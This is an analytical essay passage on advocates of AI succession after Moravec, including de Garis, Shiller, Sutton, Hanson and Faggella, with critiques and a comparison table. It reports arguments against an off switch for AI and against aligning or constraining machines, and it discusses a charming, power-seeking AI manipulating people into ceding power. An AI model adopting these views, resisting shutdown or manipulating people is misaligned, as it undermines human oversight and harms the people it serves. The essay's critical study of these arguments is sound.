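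The other difference is speed. A reader commenting on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Grace's post about their conversation, accepted that drift affects humans and AIs alike but added that everything changes much faster with AIs. Hanson told Grace that delaying change to gain more control over it would probably make little difference in the long run. He feared that too much caution would confine civilisation to the solar system, where it would slowly decay. Even if he is right about the long run, the delay would matter to people alive at the time. Past generations mostly died before their descendants became very strange to them. If machines think a thousand times faster than people, as Moravec expected of uploaded minds, a thousand years of such change could happen in one, and the humans living through it would depend on those machines for their pensions.

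## Later advocates of AI succession and what they took from Moravec (2005 to 2026)

Moravec's influence on Hanson is easy to establish, because Hanson argued with him directly and credits him with the phrase "mind children". It is harder to establish for other defenders of machine succession. Several of them argue much as Moravec did, but they could have reached the idea without him. Butler had it in 1863, and an engineer who extrapolates the growth of computing power far enough will probably reach it unaided. Quotations, citations and records of conversations are better evidence of influence than similar arguments.

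### Hugo de Garis and the artilects

The Australian-born computer scientist Hugo de Garis spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain. He bred networks of simulated neurons using a program that copied the best performers at a task, with small random changes, and discarded the rest. He called a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". His book *The Artilect War* came out in 2005, but he had written a version of it by 2001 and had set out the main ideas in a May 1989 essay, published as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990).

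Like Moravec, he started from a sum. De Garis, in a later conference paper also called *The Artilect War*, put the brain at a hundred billion neurons, each with ten thousand connections that signal up to ten times a second:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{4} \times 10 = 10^{16} \text{ bits per second}$$

If engineers could store one bit on each atom and switch it in a quadrillionth of a second, an object that fits in the hand would process about 10<sup>40</sup> bits a second, a trillion trillion times the brain's rate. He expected storage to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but ordinary memory chips are still far from that.

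De Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build such machines. "Cosmists" want to build them, as the next step in evolution and as a kind of religion for scientists. "Terrans" want to forbid them, because artilects might come to see people as pests. "Cyborgs" hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. In his scenario, the Terrans know they must strike before the machines exist, the Cosmists expect this, and the resulting war kills billions. He estimated the number of dead by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, from one million in Napoleon's time to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War. The graph has very few points, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

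In the manuscript of *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) wrote, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," but he also wanted to raise the alarm so that the public could stop the Cosmists if a majority chose to. When he asked lecture audiences to vote, they split roughly evenly, though he had expected about nine in ten to be Terrans. People who go to a lecture on building brains are not a representative sample, but the result is still surprising because his question mentioned the risk of extermination.

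De Garis defended Cosmism with a story. An alien with godlike powers visits the Earth three billion years ago, when only bacteria live there, and alters them so that they can never evolve into anything larger, which means there will be no plants, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. He thinks this would be a tragedy, even though the larger creatures went on to eat bacteria in enormous numbers. Likewise, he argues, if artilects wipe out billions of people, they may go on to produce something that people are "too dumb" to appreciate.

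The story depends on the fact that bacteria do not dread death or hope to see their grandchildren. If it were about an island of people instead, an alien who let settlers exterminate them because the settlers would write better music would have done something monstrous. Also, if humans cannot recognise what artilects would create, they have no particular reason to think it would be wonderful, and many reasons to notice what would be lost.

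De Garis wrote that to a Cosmist one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. This is also the ratio he gave between their processing rates, which suggests that he was measuring worth by speed. But he said in the later paper that the fastest supercomputers were already close to the brain's rate and far from intelligent. By that measure each of them would have been worth about one person, which nobody thought.

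De Garis was much less reassuring than Moravec about how the machines would behave. He considered the hope that artilects would respect their "parents" but said nobody could be certain of it. In the 1989 essay he had already rejected Asimov's laws of robotics for any machine that makes random changes to itself to find improvements, because its "moral circuits" might change too. Four years later Moravec proposed an elaborate version of those laws. Moravec also proposed exile in space for people who wanted to become more than human. De Garis had considered something similar, sending the Cosmists to build their artilects on a distant planet, but he doubted this would be safe because the artilects might come back.

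Despite these parallels, the evidence that Moravec influenced de Garis is thin. *Mind Children* came out a year before de Garis wrote the 1989 essay, but it is not among the essay's ten references. The later paper cites only de Garis's own book. De Garis may still have read Moravec, whom roboticists certainly talked about, but he did not use Moravec's distinctive argument that human culture is a second heredity which machines can carry. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, posted to a mailing list, Finney (1997) noted both the likeness and a difference. In both men's scenarios the machines or their builders go into space, but Moravec expected a period of calm afterwards, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to chase them.

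### Derek Shiller's argument from better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller reached the most radical conclusion of the advocates discussed here. In his academic ethics paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he argued that once people can make artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, people should engineer human extinction to make room for the new creatures.

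He assumed that people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait they wish, including consciousness, love and the capacity for joy, and that they will find it fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. He did not try to prove that artificial minds can be conscious, but he argued briefly that if artificial neurons do what real ones do, creatures made of them would act like people, and it would then be hard to deny that they feel.

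His moral premise, which he called the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. He supported it by comparing it to a principle that most people already accept, that it is wrong to benefit now by doing much greater harm to people later, for example by burning coal for cheap electricity.

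A different energy policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two a different set of people would be alive. Those who live in the hot world would not have existed in the cool one, so if their lives are worth living, burning the coal has not made them worse off. Yet most people still think burning it is wrong. Shiller concluded that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, people have just as much reason to choose a better future than the one they would otherwise get, and a world of happier artificial beings would be better.

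His proposal is much gentler than its title suggests. He rejected force and suicide, and said that nobody should be barred from having children. He suggested that humanity could dwindle over several generations, with the last people having their artificial offspring for company. He claimed only that this would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, and left open whether it would be wrong to refuse.

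Shiller answered three objections. The first was that imperfection gives life depth. He replied that the makers of artificial creatures could give them whichever imperfections are good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by chance. The second was that people should improve themselves instead. He said that starting afresh is easier than repairing a body nobody designed for repair, and that human bodies would still need a lot of land and food. The third appealed to diversity. He replied that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people, and that a small human community could remain for the sake of variety.

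Moravec's picture of the future weakens Shiller's resource argument. Shiller wrote about "our planet's resources", as if the new creatures had to live on Earth, but Moravec's machines move to space, where they work better. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so if artificial beings can use the rest, they lose almost nothing by comparison when they let humans keep the Earth. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being will still count that fraction as a loss. But Shiller's principle concerns benefits that are large relative to the sacrifice, and here people would give up their whole species to add about a two-billionth to what the machines already have.

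Extinction also seems unlikely to come about without force. If 99 in every 100 people accepted the argument and had no children, while the rest had three per couple, the population would fall to one hundredth of its old size and then grow by half in each generation. After twelve generations it would be larger than at the start, and everyone in it would be descended from people whom the argument did not persuade. Voluntary extinction would require nearly everyone to agree, generation after generation. Shiller could reply that he was describing what would be good, not predicting it, and that a token population was always acceptable. But then he is proposing fewer humans and more artificial beings, which is much easier to accept than the thesis he stated.

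Succession would also harm living people more than Shiller allowed. Many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else, and a well-designed being of just any kind would not satisfy them. Shiller regarded this preference as an attachment to one's own species, akin to racial or sexual bias. But a father who saves his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's child is not a bigot, so some partiality is permissible, and Shiller did not explain why this kind is not.

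Moravec does not appear in Shiller's footnotes or in the paper's reference list on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive. Shiller drew his argument from debates about which children parents should choose to have and about obligations to people who do not exist yet. Moravec hoped that human culture would survive among more capable successors, while Shiller cared about how well the successors' lives would go and would not have objected if they had forgotten that culture.

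He also ignored why people might want successors for their own sake, which Moravec had addressed in 1978 when he wrote that mortals hope to live on through their children and their culture. Danaher came closer in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, where he argued that making such offspring could give human lives more meaning, partly because people's lives matter more to them if others carry on after they die. His argument supports making these beings, but not stepping aside for them.

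### Richard Sutton and the inevitable succession

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is the most eminent successionist in computing. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, and received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in March 2025. In 2023 he recorded a talk called "AI Succession" for a conference in Shanghai, and he seems to have quoted Moravec's bow-out passage in it with approval. If he did, he would be the clearest case of Moravec's influence after Hanson, though he may have already held the view and liked how Moravec put it.

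Sutton gave his argument in four steps in September 2025 on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

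He concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. He did not mention Moravec in that part of the conversation.

Sutton's argument depends heavily on its first step, the lack of a world consensus, because a united humanity could decide to stop before the third step. But people can agree on one dangerous thing without sharing a view of how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Agreeing to limit advanced AI is harder because companies make money from each improvement. Moravec had used this argument against Joy, and it supports Sutton's conclusion better than the lack of a world consensus does.

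The fourth step is plausible between species, since chimpanzees now live where humans let them, but less plausible within one. Politicians decided where to drop the atomic bomb that physicists had designed. Sutton himself told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the bombs, and the people who do control them presumably don't do so because they are the cleverest. His claim may still hold when the gap in intelligence is very large and the time is long. But "inevitable" may then mean in thirty years or in three thousand, which makes an enormous difference to the people alive. Even an inevitable outcome can be worth delaying, as doctors delay death.

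Patel accepted all four steps but objected that succession could mean very different futures. Sutton had said that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship would not settle much, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing over power. When Sutton said that the present state of the world is bad enough to make him open to change, Patel replied that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have been wise to ask, before the revolution, what kind of change was on offer.

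Sutton replied that people should not feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first. He thought it better to pursue local goals, such as looking after one's family, than to try to control the universe, because people who want to shape the whole future will end up fighting each other. This advice is sensible for the far future but less so for the next few decades, because looking after a family includes caring whether it will be able to afford food.

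Patel then suggested a middle way. Parents, he said, don't plan for their son to become president, but they do try to raise honest children who would refuse to do harm if they ever got power. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop anyone from educating a child. Sutton partly agreed and added that change should be voluntary, "rather than imposed on people".

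This is hard to combine with his four steps. If succession will happen whatever anyone wants, it isn't voluntary for people who would vote against it. Moravec had the same problem in his answers to Platt. Perhaps both men meant that people cannot choose whether succession comes but can choose how they take part in it. That is a much smaller choice, though Moravec at least described some options. In his plan, a person could stay on Earth with a pension or leave for space with a severance payment.

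Sutton's version of the family comparison also differs from Moravec's. Moravec called the machines children because they inherit human culture. Sutton treats the comparison as a way of looking at them that people can adopt or decline. If so, it cannot be a reason to accept them, because anyone inclined to be horrified can choose the other description. Elsewhere he used the comparison as an argument. In an interview that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpted, he asked whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off if it does the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but parents do accept that the police may shoot their grown son if he is about to kill a crowd, and most advocates of an off switch for AI have that kind of emergency in mind. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he did not think there was "anything sacred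 about human DNA". Leithauser's complaint about Moravec's lack of loyalty to DNA applies equally to this answer, because the question was about people.

Sutton also departed from Moravec's biological model of a genetic takeover, in which one carrier of heredity replaces another. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life on planets, and now things that intelligent beings design. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he said, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it deliberately. In his account design replaces copying, and AIs might not reproduce at all. This description fits aeroplanes better than the AI of the 2020s, because engineers train language models by adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, and they understand the result poorly. Patel made a similar point when he spoke of power passing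 quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

Sutton wants less sharing of values than Moravec did. He told a conference in Edmonton that he favoured "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together to mutual benefit, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*. Markets work this way, and the arrangement is a good one between parties who each have something to offer. Moravec's Exes cooperated for similar reasons, and in their world anyone with nothing to offer was in danger.

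In the same conversation with Patel, Sutton warned that an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn things might be unable to take the results back safely, because they could contain viruses or hidden goals, and "you can lose your mind this way". Moravec had welcomed the prospect of uploaded people swapping memories, and his readers might have had a similar worry about doing so themselves.

### Robin Hanson's wider definition of descent

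Hanson is the only advocate here whom Moravec certainly influenced, but by the time of his *Quillette* essay he had changed Moravec's idea in one important way.

Moravec thought of machines as heirs to human culture, not human genes. Hanson drops this distinction by defining "genes" broadly enough to include culture, which makes an AI that learns from human culture a full descendant. He concludes that people who dread being replaced by AIs are treating their own descendants as foreigners.

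Hanson's argument is clever, but it uses "descent" in a sense that people don't usually care about in the same way. Suppose a missionary takes children from an island, raises them in his own language and faith, and never lets them go home. He has given them most of their "genes" in Hanson's sense, but their parents would not agree that the children are now mainly his. Hanson could fairly answer that the parents would grieve partly because the children had lost their language and customs, which shows how much cultural inheritance matters. But the parents would also miss the children themselves, and strangers who had learned the island's language and customs would not replace them.

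Since his exchange with Moravec over the pension in 1993, Hanson has proposed that people instead buy insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs. This deals fairly well with the bad luck that had worried Moravec, since it pays every policyholder. It does not help people who cannot afford the premium, and an insurance policy, like a pension, is only as reliable as the courts that enforce it. Moravec's scheme covered everyone from birth and relied on voters, whereas Hanson's depends on each person having the foresight to buy a policy in time.

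### Dan Faggella and the worthy successor

In June 2025, the entrepreneur and AI market researcher Dan Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor". According to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the builders of advanced AI should aim for a mind so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide how life develops from then on.

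Faggella's standard is demanding. Its two main requirements are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep generating new powers and new kinds of value. A machine without consciousness would leave the universe with nobody in it to enjoy anything, and one without autopoiesis might settle into some pleasant state and stay there forever. Yudkowsky had warned of both dangers in *Value is Fragile*, but his answer was to pass on human values in detail, whereas Faggella does not think the future's values have to be human.

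Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* also lists criteria for successors, which are that they be conscious, that they be distinct individuals rather than one merged mind, and that they have art and curiosity as well as the science that any goal requires. The uploaded minds Moravec pictured, which blend until individuality fades, would do badly on the second criterion. Moravec set no criteria when he used the words "worthy successor" in 1991.

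The shared phrase is the only obvious link between Faggella and Moravec, and it is weak evidence because two writers could easily combine the same two ordinary words independently. The evidence linking Faggella to Sutton is firmer, since Sutton was the guest on *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, the second episode of Faggella's series about worthy successors. Moravec's ideas could have reached Faggella through Sutton or through many other routes.

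Faggella held a second symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she quote only the main speakers by name, and described the event the following May in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that work on US AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

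In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and feel forms of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? He contrasted such "cosmic questions" with tying every moral hope forever to 23 chromosomes.

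One can accept nearly all of Faggella's argument without accepting its conclusion, because creating conscious machines does not require ending humanity. If consciousness is rare and precious, the eight billion conscious humans already on Earth should be the last thing to give up, and a universe with both humans and happy machines has more of it than one with machines alone. The argument needs a further reason why humans and machines cannot last together. Faggella might say that humans would hold the machines back by insisting on controlling them, but that is a reason for humans to give up some control. He might also say that no species lasts forever, but that is no reason to hasten humanity's end.

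His definition also has a practical weakness, because a worthy successor is one that "you" would gladly prefer, and a very capable machine might be good at producing that preference. A person who has spent a year talking to a charming, power-seeking AI may sincerely prefer to hand power to it. Consciousness is no easier to check. Shiller conceded that it is very reasonable to think that people could never know whether they had made a conscious machine. If so, humanity might hand the future to something that passed every test and felt nothing, as Penrose had said would follow if Searle was right.

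The guests at the symposium did not all agree. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that people should use AI to work out the best way of merging with it, then let it control its own evolution, though only a select group of humans would survive. A researcher at a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, because he thought the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human text. This is a short version of Moravec's argument from cultural heredity and has the same weakness, since the survival of human culture is not much comfort to the people who would die. Samuel had promised not to name the researcher, so it is not known whether he had read *Mind Children*.

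By then the view had also reached people who probably didn't need Moravec to arrive at it. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recounts the MIT physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that, at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for objecting. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing advanced AI as fast as possible, wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", much like Moravec's remark that he had no loyalty to DNA. But Verdon based his position on a theory that the universe favours matter that captures and uses more energy, not on Moravec's account of heredity.

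### Jan Kulveit on why the view spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asked why people find the idea attractive and set aside whether it is true. He began with the discomfort of people who work on AI. Like nearly everybody, they think of themselves as good, but they are helping to build much more capable machines and know the argument that such machines might escape human control. Even those who don't expect a catastrophe may be sad that machines will outdo them at whatever they are proud of. Others don't want to end up on the wrong side of history, or are used to thinking that technical progress is good for people.

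An idea that relieves all this discomfort has a good chance of spreading, whether or not it is true. If the machines are humanity's rightful heirs, their builder is a hero, progress is still good, and obsolescence is a kind of parenthood. Kulveit thought that nobody needs to design such an ideology, because people keep recombining old ideas and repeating the most soothing combinations. He grouped the old ideas under headings such as contempt for humanity, the claim that preferring humans is a form of bigotry, and the claim that succession is inevitable. Under the heading of AIs as our children, he quoted Moravec's bow-out passage directly above a remark of Sutton's about guiding children who grow into their own beings. The pairing is good evidence that Moravec's words are in circulation, but not that Sutton took his remark from them.

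Kulveit's explanation fits an AI company researcher who says over cocktails that they are "okay with it" well, but it fits Moravec less well. He published the idea in 1978, when roboticists faced little pressure to justify themselves and his own robot needed hours to cross a room. However, Kulveit was explaining why ideas spread, and a view may spread for reasons unrelated to its inventor.

A commenter on the essay objected that it was bad form to explain an opponent's psychology before answering the opponent's arguments, and that somebody could write a very similar essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the ideas of those who expect doom, and conceded that using several examples would have been fairer. The objection is a good one, because a belief can be true even if someone holds it only because they could not bear the alternative. Still,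 Kulveit's account gives readers a reason to check the arguments again when those arguments make their own careers look noble.

Kulveit called successionism "false and dangerous" and put his direct objections in an appendix. Some concern timing. Humanity might one day decide to hand over after long reflection, but people could first become much wiser, individually and together, and a handover chosen then would be very different from one that competition forces on people who are unprepared. He complained that successionists defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be good, and then behave as if they had shown that the succession now likely to happen is good. Shiller's paper is a fair example of the gap between the two claims, because it assumes that designers will be able to choose exactly the character of the beings they make.

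His most direct objection is about legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about a succession are force and trickery. Shiller would say there is a third way, in which people choose to have fewer children, but that leads to extinction only if almost everybody does so.

### The humanist replies

Samuel replied in *Vox* that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us"; it does not come from a cosmic vantage point. This undercuts de Garis, who asked his readers to judge humanity from the scale of the galaxies, where it looks tiny. A successionist can accept the point and still say that machines would have a point of view too, and that more of them might exist. But Samuel's argument does at least undermine the claim that machines matter more from a cosmic point of view.

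Some humanists go further and say that people don't need to prove their superiority in order to carry on. A tenant whose landlord wants to evict her does not have to show that nobody else would enjoy the flat more. It is enough that she lives there and has done nothing wrong. This seems right, and it is a good answer to anyone who wants humans to justify their existence by their usefulness, as Moravec seems to in his remark about bowing out when people "can no longer contribute". But if conscious machines come to exist, they will live here too, and the same principle would protect them. It supports neither human extinction nor permanent human rule over machines with interests of their own.

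Samuel was dissatisfied with the usual defence of humanity, which looks for fixed traits that make people unique. Pope Leo, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, wrote of a duty "to remain profoundly human", and humanists of this kind would use technology to cure diseases but not to enhance the species. Samuel answered that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming altered people's jaws long before gene editing. She reported that the philosopher Shannon Vallor called the old formulation naive. Moravec had always presented standing still as the alternative to his future, but a humanist who accepts change need only defend people's right to decide how they change.

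*Futurism* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying that successionists regard anyone who favours people over AI as carrying "a reprehensible mind virus". He thought that few people held the successionist view but that they had great influence, and the guest list in New York supports him on both points. Consent is therefore a practical question. The people who told Samuel that they were happy to see humanity go were not asking for the rest of humanity's consent, and some of them worked where the machines are built.

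### What they kept and what they left out

The table compares Moravec with the later advocates. An entry such as "no stated condition" means the person's case does not depend on that point, whatever he may believe about it.

| | Is succession inevitable? | Are machines offspring? | Must they share human values? | Must they be conscious? | Are living humans provided for? | Is consent required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
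| Moravec | Nearly; he put the chance of stopping it at "essentially zero" | Yes, through culture | He expected it at first, and expected wild machines to drift | He expected it but set no condition | Yes, by a pension and built-in laws, for a while | No, though people choose their robots and vote on the laws |
| De Garis | Probably, unless the Terrans win | Yes, but this gives parents no safety | No; he doubted that they would keep them | No stated condition | No; he expected a war | He wanted humanity to choose |
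| Shiller | No, it is a choice | Yes, and parents should prefer them | No; they should be free of human vices | Yes | Yes, people live out their lives in comfort | Yes; he ruled out force |
| Sutton | Yes | People may choose to see them so | No; cooperation can do instead | No stated condition | No scheme | He wanted change to be voluntary |
| Hanson | He expects it, and thinks delay would change little | Yes, by his definition of genes | They will at first, and then drift | No stated condition | By assets and insurance | No |
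| Faggella | Not for a worthy successor, which people must aim for | They are carriers of the same flame | No | Yes | Not part of his definition | A worthy successor is one that people would gladly prefer |

The idea that machines are our offspring has lasted best, and all of these writers use some form of it, though in different senses. Moravec based it on inherited culture, Shiller on the choice of what kind of children to have, and Sutton on how people decide to feel. The claim that the machines will share human goals has fared worst. *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, Casti's (1999) review of *Robot* in *Nature*, had a caption describing our heirs as "sharing our goals and values", but among the later advocates only Hanson relies on this claim. Some dropped it because they doubt it, as de Garis did, and others because they would not want machines to share our goals.

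Uploading, so important in *Mind Children*, is also less central to the later arguments. Sutton mentions augmented humans as one possible successor, and some of Faggella's guests hoped to merge with AI. But Shiller thought it would be easier to start from scratch, and de Garis called it naive to think that Cyborgs could prevent the war, because people would not all convert at the same speed. He imagined a mother who adds a grain of supercomputing matter to her baby's brain. A Terran would think she had killed her baby, because the grain would do a trillion times as much thinking as the brain and hardly any of the child's thoughts would be human.

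Later advocates have almost entirely dropped Moravec's pension for humans and his laws for machines. Nobody in the table after Moravec proposes taxing the machines, reserving the vote for humans, writing company law into a machine's motives, or having lawful machines police the others. Hanson's insurance and Shiller's comfortable last generation come closest, but neither includes a way to make powerful machines keep to the arrangement. People who quote Moravec have contributed to this by quoting his sentence about bowing out but not the next one, about first arranging a comfortable retirement.

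Later advocates probably have a better reason than careless quotation for leaving out Moravec's safeguards. His plan for Earth depended on keeping very intelligent machines in what he called "disenfranchised bondage", and many of today's successionists object to this. According to *Vox*, they think it wrong to keep the machines down, or even to align them with human values, since machines might become people's moral superiors. Sutton's argument about the off button is similar. Anyone who believes this cannot adopt Moravec's safeguards unchanged, because the safeguards make servants of machines that they see as humanity's heirs.

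But the pension does not require keeping AIs in bondage. Free citizens with votes and consciences also pay taxes, and this isn't generally considered slavery. If AIs join society as humanity's grown-up children, they could support their elders on the same terms as human taxpayers, and advocates who take the family comparison seriously have the most reason to insist on it. The pension would be harder to enforce, however. Moravec's voters could compel the companies to pay because only humans could vote. Once machines can vote and outnumber people, the pension lasts only as long as the machines choose to pay it.
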